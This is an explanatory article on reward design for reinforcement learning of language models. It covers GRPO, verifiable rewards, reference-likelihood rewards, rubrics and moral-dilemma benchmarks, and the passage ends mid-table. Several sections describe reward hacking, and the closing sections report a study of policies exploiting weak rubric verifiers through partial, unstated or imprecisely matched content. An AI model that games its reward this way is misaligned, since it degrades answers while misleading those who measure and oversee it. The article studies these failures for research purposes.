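# Reward design for reinforcement learning of open-ended reasoning in language models

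## What does a reward do in this kind of training, and what makes a task open-ended?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system from scores on its own behaviour. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually go through it late in training, after they have learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, in most cases, to imitate example answers. The model writes its own answers, some procedure gives each one a number, called the reward, and training raises the probability of answers like those that scored well. The model therefore gets better at whatever the reward measures, even if that differs slightly from what makes an answer good.

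Reward design is the choice of that number. The choice is fairly easy for a sum or a programming exercise, because a program can compare the answer with a known result or run the code. It is much harder for a question about what a doctor should recommend or whether someone may break a promise. Someone then has to decide whether the score should depend on the answer, the reasons behind it, or both.

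### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one according to those probabilities. The model is therefore a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In one step of training, the policy writes complete responses, called rollouts, to a batch of prompts, and a scoring procedure rates them. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the better rollouts more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. The updated policy responds to the next batch, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

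Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of his course on training language models, reduces the adjustment to a product of two factors:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which the parameters θ must move to make this token more likely under the policy π. Ψ is a single number whose sign determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and whose size determines how far. The reward affects the update only through this number. In the simplest methods, every token of a rollout gets the same Ψ, so when a response of two thousand tokens scores well, training makes all of them more likely, including those in a clumsy detour in the middle.

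Using the raw reward as Ψ would work on average, but the updates would be noisy because a raw score mixes the quality of the response with the difficulty of the prompt. A score of 0.8 is poor on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.9, and 0.3 is good where it usually gets 0.1. To reduce this noise, the training method subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the score to expect on that prompt. The difference is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the sampled response. The probabilities of all possible responses always sum to one, so the baseline's contribution averages out to zero.

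In PPO (proximal policy optimization), long the usual method for language models, the baseline comes from a critic, a second learned model that predicts the expected reward from the text so far. Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, point out that the critic is typically about as large as the policy itself, which adds substantially to the memory and compute needed for training. They also note that it is hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when the only score arrives at the end. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, its report on the reasoning model of that name, adds that a model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial response is a poor guide to the final score.

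### The group calculation

Shao and colleagues removed the critic. Their method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has the policy write a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r with index i is that rollout's reward, r̄ is the average reward of the group, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

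Suppose a model produces four rollouts for one arithmetic problem, two right and two wrong, with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. (The sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared differences by three instead of four, gives ±0.87. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* doesn't specify which to use, but the signs are the same either way.) Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

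GRPO uses two safeguards from PPO. Clipping stops the update for a token once its probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose that all four rollouts are right. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the mean is 1 and every difference from it is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as in the definitions in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). All four advantages are then zero and the rewards produce no update, although the drift penalty, a separate term, can still move the parameters a little. Four wrong answers give the same result. The problem tends to grow as the policy improves. In *DAPO* (2025), a report on a training system of that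 name, the number of prompts that the policy answered correctly every time kept rising during training, so fewer and fewer prompts in each batch had any effect. The developers discarded such prompts and sampled others, one of several changes that later methods made to GRPO.

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the gaps between scores, which matters more when the scores are matters of opinion. If a scorer rates four about equally good essays 0.82, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.80, the mean is 0.81, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two essays had scored 1 and two had scored 0. This does little harm when a program checks sums, since each answer is either right or wrong. But when a scorer's ratings vary arbitrarily by a hundredth or two, that variation can affect the update as much as a real difference in quality would. If the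 scorer avoids this by giving every competent essay the same mark, the model learns nothing from a group of such essays.

### Preferences and checkable answers

The calculation is the same wherever the scores come from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, then train the policy using the reward model's scores. The policy learns, at best, to produce text that people would prefer.

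The alternative is to check the answer. A verifier is anything that decides during training whether a response passes, and the simplest kind is a short program. Lambert, Morrison, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They replaced the reward model in RLHF with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Their roughly 30,000 prompts covered school arithmetic, competition mathematics and instructions where a program can check whether the response complied. The gains were modest. Their smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, went from 84.3% to 87.6% on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH, while its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. They also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's, but using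 the verifier alone worked better.

The source of the reward and the training method are separate choices, though they are easy to confuse because GRPO and RLVR became famous at the same time. The Tülu developers used PPO with a verifier, and Shao and colleagues had earlier used GRPO with a learned reward model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) survey more than 250 papers in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. They put the approaches into one formal framework and conclude that they differ mainly in what the reward means and much less in the structure of the algorithm.

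RLVR spread in 2025 after DeepSeek-AI reported that training with rule-based rewards, and no human-written reasoning to imitate, had raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method was also fairly easy to copy because it needed neither a reward model nor a critic, and the company released its models publicly.

In that experiment, the policy wrote 16 rollouts for each question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. A reward that scores the final answer regardless of the reasoning behind it is called an outcome reward.

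*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database behind them, and games as areas where such checks work. It adds that training can then go wrong only when a response passes the check without being correct, for example when a program exploits weak tests. "Only" understates the problem, since passing a check is seldom the same as being correct. Some mathematics is also hard to check. DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of its training data because it is difficult to determine whether they are right.

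### Open-ended tasks

For the purpose of reward design, a task is open-ended when it has several acceptable answers, no program can check them, and the quality of an answer depends on the support given for it.

In one moral dilemma, a nurse discovers that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose last night. The patient came to no harm, the colleague has told nobody, and she will probably lose her job if the mistake comes out. One sensible person would report it at once, and another would first give the colleague a day to come forward herself. Many answers are still bad, such as altering the patient's chart. The answer "report it" is worth little from anyone who doesn't explain what the hospital owes its next patients and why that outweighs loyalty to a friend.

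A medical question can be open-ended even when the answer is yes or no. One example is whether an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of a stroke, should take a blood thinner after falling twice this winter. The drug makes a stroke less likely but a dangerous bleed more likely. Competent physicians can disagree, and a good answer depends on why she fell, how well her kidneys work and which outcome she fears more. A program can find the word "yes" in a response but can't tell whether the reasons are sound.

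All three properties are needed. A programming exercise has many acceptable solutions, but tests can separate the working ones from the broken ones. A poem has many acceptable versions and no program to check them, but it doesn't need to include reasons that support it. The subject alone doesn't determine whether a task is open-ended. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, some of them on health and medicine, with a reward of 1 for the matching option and 0 for any other. This format makes medical questions checkable by changing the task. The reward depends on a letter, which a model can get right through poor reasoning or luck, whereas the physician with the 82-year-old patient has no list of options.

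Whether a task is open-ended also depends on the tools available for checking answers. A proof in ordinary English is nearly open-ended, because many different proofs may be acceptable and their worth lies entirely in the argument. If the same proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check it line by line. No such language exists for the nurse's dilemma. For tasks like hers, developers use a judge, which is a language model that scores responses, and often give it a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria.

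### The reasoning and the reasons given

A judge of an open-ended answer could read two texts. The chain of thought is what the model writes while working out the problem, before it answers. The justification is the support it gives a reader for the answer. The two may not contain the same reasons, and either could be good while the other is bad. For example, a model's chain of thought might settle on the blood thinner because the question seemed to hint at it, while the justification gives only stroke risk as the reason.

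DeepSeek's training shows that a model's chain of thought can be separate from the justification given to the reader. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and the part meant for the reader contained only the final answer, without support. To make training examples for the later model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI had another model turn the chain of thought into a readable solution, with instructions to stay faithful to it and add no new steps. The justification was therefore written afterwards by a different model. DeepSeek-AI's reward for helpfulness then covered only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while its reward for harmlessness covered both. A designer who wants to reward "good reasoning" has to say which text they mean, because a model can improve one without changing the other.

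### Reward hacking

The update rule reinforces anything that raises the score, including behaviour nobody wanted. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, and a model can do it without intending to. For example, if a judge gives credit for each risk mentioned in an answer about blood thinners, rollouts with longer lists of risks get positive advantages. After enough steps, the model may get a higher score for worse advice that lists twenty risks, most of them irrelevant to the patient.

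DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for its mathematics, coding and logic tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. It had no rules for scoring general requests, so it used reward models that it had trained on preferences and on safety labels. It added the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. The company named writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. Where it could not get a reliable reward, it relied on examples from human annotators and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

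## What can stand in for a right answer when a task has none?

When a task has no checkable answer, many other developers start with a reference answer, a trusted response to the same prompt written by a person or a stronger model. The reward then has to credit good responses that differ from the reference in wording and sometimes in substance.

Counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer is a poor way to reward it. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. GPT-4 rated 38.9% of the model's answers to general questions and writing instructions at 4 or 5 out of 5 before training, and 8.8% after. A model can raise this kind of score by reproducing the reference's stock phrases,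 and it loses credit for making the same point in other words.

### The probability of a reference answer

Another use of the reference sets the policy's own answer aside. In Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, the policy writes a chain of thought, and the training program then inserts the reference where the policy's answer would have gone. The reward depends on how probable the reference is at that point. If the reasoning is good, a good answer should be a likely continuation of it. In its plain form, the reward for rollout i is

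$$r_i = \sum_{j} \log \pi(y_j \mid q, c_i, y_{<j})$$

where q is the prompt, c with index i is that rollout's chain of thought, and the y's are the tokens of the reference. No judge is necessary, because the model supplies the probabilities itself.

Xu and colleagues found that this plain sum is a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning. Their main task was to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. For one prompt, they ranked 16 rollouts by hand, and the sum agreed only weakly with their ranking. A chain of thought in which the model gave up on the problem scored higher than one in which it correctly worked out which section of the paper had moved. Most tokens in the reference had about the same probability whatever the reasoning, and only three varied clearly.

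The other tokens can outweigh those three. Suppose good reasoning raises the probability of each of the three tokens from 0.1 to 0.5, which adds 3 × ln 5, or about 4.8, to the sum of log-probabilities. If the same chain of thought also makes each of a hundred other tokens 5% less probable, the sum loses about 5.1, and the better reasoning gets the lower reward.

The remedy is to count a reference token more heavily the more its log-probability varies across the chains of thought in the group. A further correction deals with tokens that give each other away. If the reference is "Lionel Messi" and the reasoning has pointed to the wrong player, "Lionel" will be improbable, but "Messi" will be probable as soon as "Lionel" stands in front of it. Xu and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that each token has when the chain of thought is masked:

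$$r_i = \sum_{j} w(\sigma_j)\,\big[\log \pi(y_j \mid q, c_i, y_{<j}) - \log \pi(y_j \mid q, c_{\text{masked}}, y_{<j})\big]$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the token's log-probability across the group, and the weight w grows with σ. If the masked text is the same for every rollout, as it appears to be from the formula, then the subtracted term is too, and GRPO's baseline cancels it. Most of the improvement must then come from the weights.

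After training with the weighted reward, a 14-billion-parameter model's revisions beat GPT-4o's 51.8% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge and 58.8% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was. The best version trained with the plain sum won 47.9% and 51.0% of the time, and the model before this training won 43.8% and 48.6%. The test set had only about 240 paragraphs, so the gap between the two rewards under the GPT-4o judge could be chance. The choice of reward had a much larger effect on the length of the reasoning. Chains of thought grew from about 1,000 tokens to more than 2,500 with the weighted reward, but shrank to fewer than 100 with the plain sum because the policy learned to leave the reasoning out.

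This reward doesn't measure the quality of the answer the policy writes. Policies began to append explanations to their revised paragraphs, so Xu and colleagues had to penalize answers whose length differed from the reference's. The reward has a more basic weakness when a task has several defensible conclusions. If the reference for the nurse's dilemma is "report it at once", a careful argument for giving the colleague a day earns less than a careless argument for reporting, because it makes the reference less probable.

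*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to creative writing and to single steps of the reasoning. The paper gives some evidence that reasoning matters in creative writing. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 25.7 on a creative writing benchmark. Its score rose to 31.8 when it was given chains of thought from LongCat, a stronger model, but only to 26.3 with chains of thought from DeepSeek.

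Their method recomputes the reference's log-probability after each step of the chain of thought. A step counts as productive if it contains a marker of second thoughts, such as "wait" or "but", and raises that log-probability. With K productive steps, the reward is

$$R_{\text{self}} = \tanh(K/\tau)$$

where τ sets how quickly the reward levels off. If τ were 3, one productive step would earn 0.32, three would earn 0.76 and six 0.96, so a policy gains little by adding second thoughts indefinitely. The size of each improvement doesn't matter. Jiang and colleagues chose this to keep small fluctuations from inflating the reward, but it also means that a "wait" that achieves nothing earns full credit whenever the probability happens to drift upwards.

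A second reward scores the finished response by the reference's log-probability after the whole rollout, both reasoning and response. Each rollout's reward is the fraction of its group that scores lower on this measure. The total is a weighted average of the two rewards. Llama-3.1-8B's average benchmark score rose from 18.47 to 40.97, but the gain can't be credited to the reward alone because the model had supervised training on 20,000 synthetic reasoning traces before reinforcement learning.

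### Required content

A program can also look for the facts and ideas that a reference contains. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, have a language model list the key points that an answer must address and then pick out, for each point, the short keywords that express it in the reference. During training, code finds those keywords in each response and compares the two sequences:

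$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{LCS}(K^m_{\text{ref}},\, K^m_{\text{resp}})}{\max(|K^m_{\text{ref}}|,\, |K^m_{\text{resp}}|)}$$

M is the number of key points, each K is a sequence of matched keywords, and LCS is the length of the longest subsequence that the two sequences share in the same order.

Suppose the reference for the 82-year-old patient has "stroke", "kidney function" and "bleeding" in that order under one key point. A response with "kidney function", "stroke", "bleeding" keeps two of them in order and scores 2/3. A response that has all three in order and then repeats "stroke" three more times scores 3/6, so repeating keywords lowers the score. Jiang and colleagues use three references per prompt and take the best match for each key point. They average the result with a style reward from small programs, which a language model writes in advance to check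 properties such as length and formatting.

They also trained the same base models with GRPO on 10,000 prompts under several other rewards, so the rewards can be compared directly. The table gives averages over five instruction-following benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Word overlap with the reference | 23.8 | 31.6 |
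| Probability of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Judge with a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The likelihood reward here is RLPR, not the weighted version of Xu and colleagues. The keyword reward comes out ahead, but its lead is largest on the two benchmarks that test whether a response obeys explicit instructions. For the smaller model, it beat the learned reward model by 4.9 and 3.6 points on those benchmarks, but by only 1.3 and 1.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole responses. The style checks may explain part of this difference. Training a model to imitate 100,000 reference answers, with no reinforcement learning, also reached 30.5 and 38.5, although it used ten times as much data.

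Keyword matching can't distinguish a claim from its denial. An answer that mentions "stroke" only to dismiss the risk gets the same credit as one that weighs it properly. Matching also gives no credit for a sound consideration that is absent from all three references.

### A small learned scorer

Li and colleagues, whose ROUGE experiment went badly, replaced word overlap with a learned scorer called PrefBERT. It has 150 million parameters, about a twentieth of the size of the reward model they tested it against. It takes a reference and a response together and predicts the response's rating on a scale of 1 to 5. They converted each rating s in a set of about 19,000 rated answers to (s − 1)/4, so that a 4 became 0.75, and trained PrefBERT to minimize the squared difference between this number and its output. They then used the output as the reward in GRPO.

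After training with PrefBERT, a policy with 3 billion parameters got a GPT-4 rating of at least 4 on 70.7% of test prompts, up from 53.2% before training. Training with the larger reward model, which needs no reference, gave 71.6%. Training with BERTScore, an older measure that compares the meanings of words in two texts, gave 47.9%, lower than before training. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model's figure is too high, because the policies trained with it wrote long answers and language models used as judges tend to rate longer answers higher.

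PrefBERT needs little enough compute to score every rollout, but it compares each response with only one reference. It also learned to score answers from a fixed set of texts. The policy's responses may grow unlike those texts during RL, and a model this small encodes little knowledge for checking whether a medical argument is sound. Because PrefBERT's scores are continuous, GRPO's division by their standard deviation can magnify meaningless differences between them.

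### Choices and rankings

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turn such preferences into multiple-choice questions that a program can grade. They take about 20,000 prompts from existing preference datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and show the policy both responses in random order. The policy reasons about which is better and then picks one. It receives a reward of 1 for picking the preferred response and 0 for picking the rejected one. This trains the policy to judge answers it is given, in the hope that the reasoning it learns will also help it write its own.

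On a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, the method averaged 40.76 over seven benchmarks, 3.29 points higher than ordinary training with a reward model (37.47). Almost three quarters of that gain came from two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Creative Writing V3. The preference data alone don't explain the result. Zhang and colleagues used the same pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one without any reasoning, and the average rose only from 32.66 to 33.77. But on a model with no prior training in long reasoning, the method's gain over training with a reward model was only 0.50 points.

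Training on choices alone also made the responses collapse in length, since the policy never had to write more than a letter after its reasoning. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues mixed in a small set of ordinary prompts scored by a reward model, so the method still partly relies on the reward model it was meant to replace. The verifier is also only as good as the preference labels. If the two responses reach opposite but defensible conclusions about the nurse, the "right" letter depends on which side the annotator took.

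A judge can make the same kind of comparison between the policy's own rollouts. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on the same data, one that outputs a number and one that compares two responses in writing and names the better. The second was clearly more accurate at ranking responses, but policies trained with it did hardly any better. The usual way to get a number from such a judge is to take the probability of the token that names the winner. After the judge has reasoned to a verdict, that probability often collapses and carries little information about how much better the winner is.

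Their method, ranking-based reward construction or RRC, uses only the verdicts. The judge compares the rollouts in a group with each other, and each rollout's reward is proportional to its number of wins:

$$r_i = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,o_i \succ o_j\,]$$

where α is a scaling factor and the bracket counts 1 if the judge prefers response i to response j. In a group of four with a clear order, the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0 (with α at 1), and GRPO turns them into advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

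The policy scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with RRC and 35.8% when trained with rewards based on token probabilities. On Arena-Hard v2, the scores were 11.2% and 8.0%. Wang and colleagues argue that the number of wins also reflects how large the differences in quality are. This is only partly true, because any four responses with a clear order get the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, whether they are nearly equal or range from excellent to useless.

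Comparisons can also contradict each other. The judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves each with one win. RRC repeats the comparisons, takes majority votes and looks for the order that conflicts with the fewest votes. All this takes a lot of compute. A group of 16 rollouts contains 120 pairs, and even a sorting procedure that skips many of them calls the judge dozens of times per prompt. A variant that takes less compute compares each rollout with a few fixed anchor responses instead.

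### Rubrics

A ranking gives an order but no reasons for it. With a rubric, the judge checks one criterion at a time instead. The usual score is the weight of the positive criteria that the response meets, plus the weight of the negative criteria that it avoids, divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\, m_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1-m_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

where m is 1 if the response does what criterion j describes and 0 if it doesn't.

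A short rubric for the nurse's dilemma might have four criteria:

- +3: explains what the hospital owes its next patients
- +2: weighs that duty against the harm to the colleague
- +1: proposes a concrete next step
- −2: recommends altering the patient's chart

The total weight is 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8. A response scores (3 + 1)/8 = 4/8 if it meets the first and third criteria but recommends altering the chart. If it avoids that fault, it scores (3 + 1 + 2)/8 = 6/8. A blank response scores 2/8 because it doesn't recommend altering the chart. Adding up points has a weakness, since a response can advise falsifying a medical record and still get half marks for meeting other criteria. A designer can give the fault a larger weight, but has to foresee how much it matters.

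Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, brought such rubrics from evaluation into training. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, they had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, working from a reference answer. They phrased faults positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", which gives the same arithmetic as the formula above. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for faults to avoid. They point out that a verifier for mathematics is a special case of a rubric, in which the only criterion is that the answer is correct.

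Gunjal and colleagues ran an experiment on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and varied the information given to the judge. The policy scored 23.9% when the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 with no other guidance, and 31.7% when the judge could compare the response with a reference answer. It scored 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference, 35.9% with rubrics based on the reference, and 34.8% with the physicians' own rubrics. The weakest rubric variant beat the judge with a reference by only 0.3 points, though Gunjal and colleagues describe it as significantly better. Much of a good rubric's value seems to come from the expert answer it is based on.

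Gunjal and colleagues found that policies did better overall when the judge read the whole rubric, weighed the criteria itself, and gave a single mark from 1 to 10 than when a formula combined the criteria using fixed weights. Fixed weights make it easier to see why a response scored as it did, but they found them brittle and hard to tune. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt, because the generic criteria missed what each case required.

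In their main experiments, GPT-4o mini judged responses both in training and in the evaluation on HealthBench, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect that judge's preferences. Their policies also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the judge's preferences hardly matter. In the comparison by Jiang, Wang and colleagues, however, the rubric judge did no better than an ordinary reward model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes two later systems that use rubrics. One did best with verifiable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones. The other uses rubrics to penalize spurious steps in mathematical solutions that reach a correct answer.

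### Can a rubric for a moral dilemma be neutral?

*MOREBENCH* (2025) is the largest attempt to write rubrics for moral reasoning, with 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria. It was designed to evaluate models, but the same criteria can serve as a reward. In one case, a climbing team has a last chance to collect valuable medical data near a Himalayan summit, but its most reliable climber is showing mild signs of altitude sickness. The model advises a person in about three fifths of the cases, including this one, and in the rest it is an AI system that must act by itself.

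The developers recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, almost two thirds of them with doctorates. For each case, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria, each specific to the case and limited to a single point, and gave each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), with no zero. A second expert then reviewed the rubric and could add or edit criteria. Every criterion belongs to one of five dimensions:

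| Dimension | What the criteria cover | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Relevant considerations and hidden assumptions | 38.6% |
| Logical process | How the considerations bear on each other | 24.2% |
| Helpful outcome | Available actions and their implications | 16.1% |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13.1% |
| Harmless outcome | Avoidance of illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% |

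About three quarters of the criteria concern the reasoning, and the rest concern the advice. Because a longer text has more chances to meet a criterion, the benchmark also reports a version of the score that falls in proportion to length, relative to a standard length of 1,000 characters.

To choose a judge, the developers compared several models with human experts on 7,176 decisions about whether a response met a criterion. The best model, GPT-5, reached an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed criteria and false credit) of 77.5 out of 100 in its weakest category. The developers chose a far cheaper model that scored 76.3. A policy trained on such verdicts would receive a fair number of wrong ones, and it would also learn to exploit whatever the criteria leave out.

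A rubric of this kind should give the same score to equally good arguments for opposite conclusions. The developers tested this on 30 cases. One group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.56). The developers conclude that the rubrics don't favour one line of reasoning over another.

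The test can miss biased rubrics. Suppose the rubric for the climbers gives much higher scores to arguments for turning back, and the rubric for another case gives much higher scores to arguments for taking the risk. Since the first group's conclusions were random, it would have the favoured conclusion in about half the cases, and the second group would have it in the other half. The two averages would then be about equal even if every rubric favoured one conclusion. A better test would measure the size of the gap within each case, regardless of its direction, and compare it with the gap between two equally good arguments for the same conclusion.

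Careful wording can keep a rubric from openly favoring one conclusion. A response can satisfy "weighs the duty to patients against the harm to the colleague" whatever it concludes about the nurse, but "recommends reporting the error at once" rewards only one answer. The choice of considerations can also bias a rubric, though less visibly. If five criteria concern patients and one concerns the colleague, a response that argues mainly from loyalty will lose points even though no criterion mentions the verdict. A second reviewer helps with this only if they would have chosen different considerations.

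A rubric can also be too neutral, and one that gave equal credit to altering the chart would be useless. The expert has to decide which conclusions are defensible before writing criteria that are fair to them, and people disagree about that too. In *MOREBENCH-THEORY*, a companion set of 150 cases, experts wrote each rubric explicitly from the standpoint of one of five ethical theories, such as Kant's ethics of duty or Bentham's utilitarianism. The same reasoning can therefore be good under one theory and poor under another, so a developer who used these rubrics for training would still have to choose a theory.

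## How do models exploit judges and rubrics, and what reduces it?

A policy can raise its rubric score without writing better responses, even when experts agree on the rubric. The verifier, here the language model that checks each criterion, may credit a response with something it doesn't contain. The rubric may also omit something important, so that even a perfect verifier rewards the wrong responses.

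In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI measured these two causes separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own weighted rubric. One verifier supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored some of the responses but had no effect on training. Because the panel used the same rubrics as the verifier, any gap between their scores comes from the verifier.

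In each field, one policy trained with a weak verifier and another with a strong one. The weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92.1% in both fields. Most of the weak verifier's errors were false positives. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts wrongly gave credit and 4.4% wrongly withheld it.

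### When the verifier misreads the rubric

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects, counted by weight:

$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\, N_t\, J_t}{\sum w\, N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria of 300 test prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion at checkpoint t but not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

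Suppose the verifier has begun to credit four criteria with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1. If the whole panel rejects the first and the last, the rate is (3 + 1)/8, or 50%. A criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as an error.

With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Late in the medical run, about two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that the panel unanimously considered unmet. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak verifier and larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

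The rate is a share, so it can rise because genuine improvements become rarer, even if the policy doesn't exploit the verifier more often. In the weak medical run, the panel's own score rose from 0.25 to 0.36 in the first 200 steps and was still 0.36 at step 450, so there were few real gains to count after step 200.

The panel can also be wrong. On about 3,200 expert labels in each of the two fields, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The strong verifier did about as well, scoring 80.2 and 80.1, so some of the 15–28% that the panel rejected in the strong runs may be the panel's mistakes. The weak verifier scored only 76.3 and 74.5, so the evidence against it is stronger.

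Scores on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics and used a different judge, are further evidence of harm. The score of the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter of the earlier gain, although the scores they list imply about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that.

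They also had a language model describe and sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. Three kinds of error covered nearly all of them. For the 82-year-old patient considering a blood thinner, they might look like this:

- Partial satisfaction (36.0% of cases): the criterion asks for both the stroke risk and the bleeding risk. The response covers only strokes, and the verifier passes it.
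- Unstated content (34.6%): the criterion asks why the patient needs a kidney test. The response recommends the test without giving a reason, and the verifier passes it.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%): the criterion asks for a warning that weak kidneys can let the drug build up in the blood. The response remarks that kidney health matters at her age, and the verifier passes it.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Crediting unstated content is especially damaging for open-ended reasoning, because if the verifier fills in the missing steps of an argument, the policy can earn the reward for a justification by stating only the conclusion.

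### When the rubric leaves something out

The three panel models compared the original model with the policy trained on medical prompts using the strong verifier. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy did worse.

| Quality rated without the prompt's rubric | Original model | Trained policy |
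|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

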